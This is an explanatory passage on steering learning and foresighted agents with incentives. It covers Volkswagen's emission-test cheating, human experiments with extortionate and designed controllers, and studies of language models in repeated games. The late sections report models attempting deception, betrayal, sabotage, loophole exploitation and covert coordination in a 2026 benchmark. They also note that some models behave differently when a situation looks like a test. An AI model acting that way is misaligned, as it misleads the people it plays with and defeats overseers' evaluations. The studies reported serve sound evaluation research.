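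Nobody had yet received the payment in June, so the drop must have come from parents expecting it. These parents behaved like the foresighted plant, but they had good reason to look ahead because the payment was large and its date was clear. A household has much less reason to plan for a small change in how a central bank reacts to inflation.

Foresight causes more trouble when the plant uses it to appear to meet a target without meeting it. Volkswagen knew how American regulators tested diesel cars for nitrogen oxides, and it installed software that recognised the test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road from two Volkswagen models and found 5 to 20 times the legal limit in one and 15 to 35 times in the other. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling about 482,000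 cars with this software in the United States, with emissions of up to 40 times the limit.

Volkswagen was a foresighted plant whose cars were rule-following plants. Repeating the laboratory test a thousand times would have given the regulators a very precise estimate of the cars' emissions in the laboratory, when they needed to know the emissions on the road. The road measurements exposed the problem because the software did not detect test conditions there.

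### People facing extortion

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program that uses an extortionate zero-determinant strategy can take a fixed, unequal share of the gains from cooperation. A person who wants only money should give in and cooperate. In 2014 Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested whether people do, by having them play 60 rounds against either an extortionate program or a generous one, which was not designed to outscore them.

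The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents in every match, but less than the generous programs did. People facing extortion refused to cooperate fully, which lowered their own earnings and lowered the program's even more.

One explanation is that people's payoffs include fairness. Suppose that a person loses α points of satisfaction for each point by which the program is ahead. With Axelrod's payoffs and a program that takes three times the person's gains, if the person earns 1 + z, then the program earns 1 + 3z and is ahead by 2z. The person's satisfaction is

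1 + z − 2αz = 1 + (1 − 2α)·z

Here α is the weight the person gives to the gap between the program's score and their own. If α is below one half, more cooperation makes the person better off. Above one half, the person does best by always defecting, which gives both sides 1 point. With α = 0.6, for example, full cooperation gives the person 1.91 points and the program 3.73. After subtracting 0.6 times the gap, this is worth only 0.82 to the person, less than the 1 they get from defecting, so they refuse to cooperate.

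On this account, the person is still an optimiser, but the controller assumed the wrong payoff for them. A program that demands χ times the person's gains gets cooperation only if χ is below 1 + 1/α, which is about 2.7 for α = 0.6. A researcher can test this explanation by estimating α from one demand and then checking whether the same person gives in to a smaller one. Without such a test, "fairness" could explain any refusal after the fact.

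But people may also refuse in order to teach the opponent. Someone who thinks the opponent is a person, or can at least change, may accept a loss now to get better terms later. Such foresight would be sensible even for someone who cares only about money, but it fails here because the program never changes.

Zhijian Wang and colleagues reported a different result in 2016. When participants played 500 rounds and knew that their opponent was a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and people eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

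This result fits both explanations, since a person may neither resent a computer nor expect to teach it anything. A better test would be to tell people that the program follows a fixed rule but that its earnings go to another participant. People who refused only in order to teach the program should then give in, while people who cared about fairness should still refuse.

Lutz Becks and Manfred Milinski let people play both roles in a 2019 experiment. When the player who finished ahead received a bonus, some players extorted their partners and persisted even when the partners resisted, and the partners gave in. The resistance still lowered the extortioners' payoffs so much that extortion was worthwhile only because of the bonus. Without a bonus, players tended to be generous. The bonus gave the extortioner a reason to hold out, much as a conservative central banker's preferences make a promise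 of low inflation easier to keep.

In the long experiment, people playing against an extortionate program gradually accepted its terms, as a learning plant would. In the short experiment, their behavior was consistent with either a learning plant whose payoff includes fairness or a foresighted plant that had misjudged the controller.

### A designed controller with human players

Wang's group also ran the experiment in which a computer used rewards and taxes to select an equilibrium. *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design* describes a game with five strategies and two equilibria. In the first, players use strategies 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and in the second they use only 4 and 5, again equally often.

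The experimenters worked with a model in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than average. Without control, play that strays from the first equilibrium tends to spiral back. The controller adds a number b to the rate at which these spirals grow, so that a small deviation changes over time t by the factor

exp((b − 1/3)·t)

With b = 0, a deviation from the first equilibrium shrinks by 28 percent per unit of the model's time. With b = 0.8, it grows by 59 percent, which should drive players towards the second equilibrium. The change from shrinking to growing happens at b = 1/3.

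Thirty students played in groups of five, with b set to −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 or 0.8. Each session lasted 360 rounds of about two seconds. Play moved towards the first equilibrium for the three lower values and towards the second for the two higher ones. It moved faster when b was further from one third. As the model also predicted, players kept cycling through strategies 1, 2 and 3 when b was low but not when it was high.

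All three predictions held with people, which is impressive for a controller designed entirely from theory. However, the sample is small, and the evidence for the match is mainly a comparison of graphs of theory and experiment. The paper also reports 40 sessions, although six groups playing eight sessions each would make 48.

The students were also paid by their rank within a group. The student with the highest total score earned 250 yuan, the next 200, and so on down to 50. A reward that raised everyone's score equally therefore earned them no extra money, although players in the model care about points. The model may have worked anyway because two seconds gave the students little time to do anything except move towards whatever had just scored well.

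This is how a learning plant behaves. The experiment provides little evidence about foresight, because the students had no reason to expect b to change during a session and could not influence it.

### Learning from rewards or from beliefs

A person can learn from rewards alone, by repeating actions that were rewarded before, or can form beliefs about what the opponent will do next. If a plant learns only from rewards, the controller can train it by choosing the reward for each action. A plant that forms beliefs about the controller may also predict how the controller will change its strategy as it learns.

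Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, designed a game that separates the two. Each player has two actions, and in equilibrium both players expect the same earnings. The first player should choose the action with their highest payoff two thirds of the time, while the second player should choose theirs only one third of the time, because the opponent can exploit anyone who chooses it more often.

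Sixty-four people played two blocks of 100 rounds against each other. Those in the second role chose the tempting action in 48 percent of rounds in the first block and 45 percent in the second. Only 15 percent of them earned more than their opponents.

Griessinger and colleagues then fitted three main learning models to each person's choices:

- a reward learner, which repeats whatever has paid off,
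- fictitious play, which best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies,
- an influence model, which also allows for how the player's own last move will change what the opponent does next.

The influence model best fit most people, while the reward learner best fit fewer than 10 percent. In the second role, people whose play better fit the more sophisticated models also played closer to equilibrium and lost by smaller margins, but their total earnings were not significantly higher.

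In another experiment, 76 people played against two programs, one using fictitious play and the other using the influence model. They knew their opponent was an algorithm that adapted to their choices. The mix of learning styles was similar to that in the first experiment. People in the first role earned more against fictitious play, the simpler program, than against the influence model, while people in the second role did about equally well against both.

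A better fit shows only that one formula describes people's choices better than the others, not that people think this way. But it agrees with the co-adaptation experiments, in which people found out how a fast machine reacted to them. Most people here fit between the learning and the foresighted plant, because they learned from past moves but also allowed for the effect of their own moves on the opponent. A controller that assumed simple reward learning would have been wrong about nine in ten people.

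### Language models in repeated games

A language model can read about a policy before the policy affects it, so it can show foresight without learning anything during the game. An engineer can test this foresight more cleanly in a model than in people by restarting the model from the same record of past play and changing only the text about the future.

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran a similar test in 2025. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments and varied the probability that each round would be the last. If that probability is 10 percent, a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 times as much as one now, and steady cooperation is the best reply to tit for tat. If it is 75 percent, the next round's payoff is worth a quarter as much as one now, and steady cooperation is no longer the best reply. Google's Gemini models almost stopped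 cooperating at 75 percent, while OpenAI's models mostly continued. Gemini behaved like a foresighted plant and OpenAI's models more like rule-followers, though both had the same information.

Models can also predict an opponent correctly and still fail to respond. In 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play short repeated games. In one game, the two sides wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. GPT-4 did poorly against an opponent that alternated between the two outcomes, even though it could predict the alternation when asked. It played better when it had to make a prediction before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, like the unforgiving machine that Mu and Guo's player might meet. GPT-4 mostly behaved like a rule-following plant in these games.

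In 2025, Chanwoo Park and colleagues presented a study of whether language models have low regret. GPT-4's regret often grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as a no-regret learner's should, but in some simple cases it did not. The team also proposed a training method to reduce regret.

Experiments like this can refute low regret more easily than they can confirm it. If a model has a regret of 10 after 100 rounds, its regret could be growing as √T or as T/10. After 10,000 rounds, it would be 100 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Only in the first case would the model be a no-regret learner, against which a patient controller can be sure of getting close to its Stackelberg value. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failures are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

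Language models can also be shaped, at least during training. Marta Emili Garcia Segura and colleagues (2025) trained one language-model agent to influence another that was still learning. The first agent steered the second into outcomes the first could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, and into better cooperation in games where both could gain. The second agent was a learning plant in the full sense because its parameters changed between games. After training, a model can adapt only through the text it is given, so this result may not apply to trained models.

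The most recent evidence covers more models and many more games. In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) built a system that takes a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, and encourages it by changing a game's rules, the opponents, what the player reads, or several of these at once. They tested five models (Qwen3.8 Max Prime, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol) on 204 scenarios, with three trials per model. They told the models to "play to win the game".

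| Behaviour | Share of episodes in which models attempted it |
|---|---|
| Cooperation | 79.6% |
| Deception | 54.8% |
| Betrayal | 49.7% |
| Sabotage | 43.1% |
| Exploitation of loopholes | 30.3% |
| Covert coordination | 13.3% |

The system looks for games in which deception or betrayal is useful, so these rates do not measure how often models deceive or betray in general. Comparing these games with matched games that lack the changes gives a better measure of control. Where this was possible, the changes raised attempts by 10.9 percent on average, so many of the attempts would presumably have happened anyway.

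The models therefore respond to the game's setup, but we can't tell from the 10.9 percent average what kind of plant they are. The average combines reactions to changes in opponents' moves, which even a rule-follower could show, with reactions to new rules, which may require foresight.

Gu and colleagues also found that opponents need to be believable. Human reviewers judged 13 of 30 episodes realistic when the opponent followed a complete script, and 29 of 30 when a language model handled everything except a few scripted moves. Some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test, so an engineer may identify a response that holds only during tests, as regulators did with Volkswagen's cars.

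### Acting as if one had a payoff

A model that plays to win acts as if points were its payoff. It does so partly because it was prompted to, and a different prompt might make it act as if its payoff were a fair result or a quick end to the game. Good play therefore does not show that the model has a payoff of its own, in the sense that a firm wants profit or a driver wants to get home.

A controller may not need to know whether an AI model actually pursues points or only acts as if it does. If the model's choices always match those of a player who maximises points, the controller can set incentives as it would for that player and get the same results. The difference matters when something changes that should not affect such a player. Suppose an engineer offers 3 extra points for cooperating and the model cooperates. If it still cooperates after the engineer rewords the instructions without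 changing their meaning, points are a useful description of what it responds to. If it stops, the engineer has learned only how the model responds to one prompt, and cannot rely on the incentive under another.

The same test applies to people. The students in the controller experiment acted as if they wanted points, although their pay depended on rank. The model of their behaviour predicted well under the five settings the experimenters tried. It might fail under a sixth setting that gave everyone more points but left their ranks unchanged, if the students noticed that the extra points would not raise their pay.
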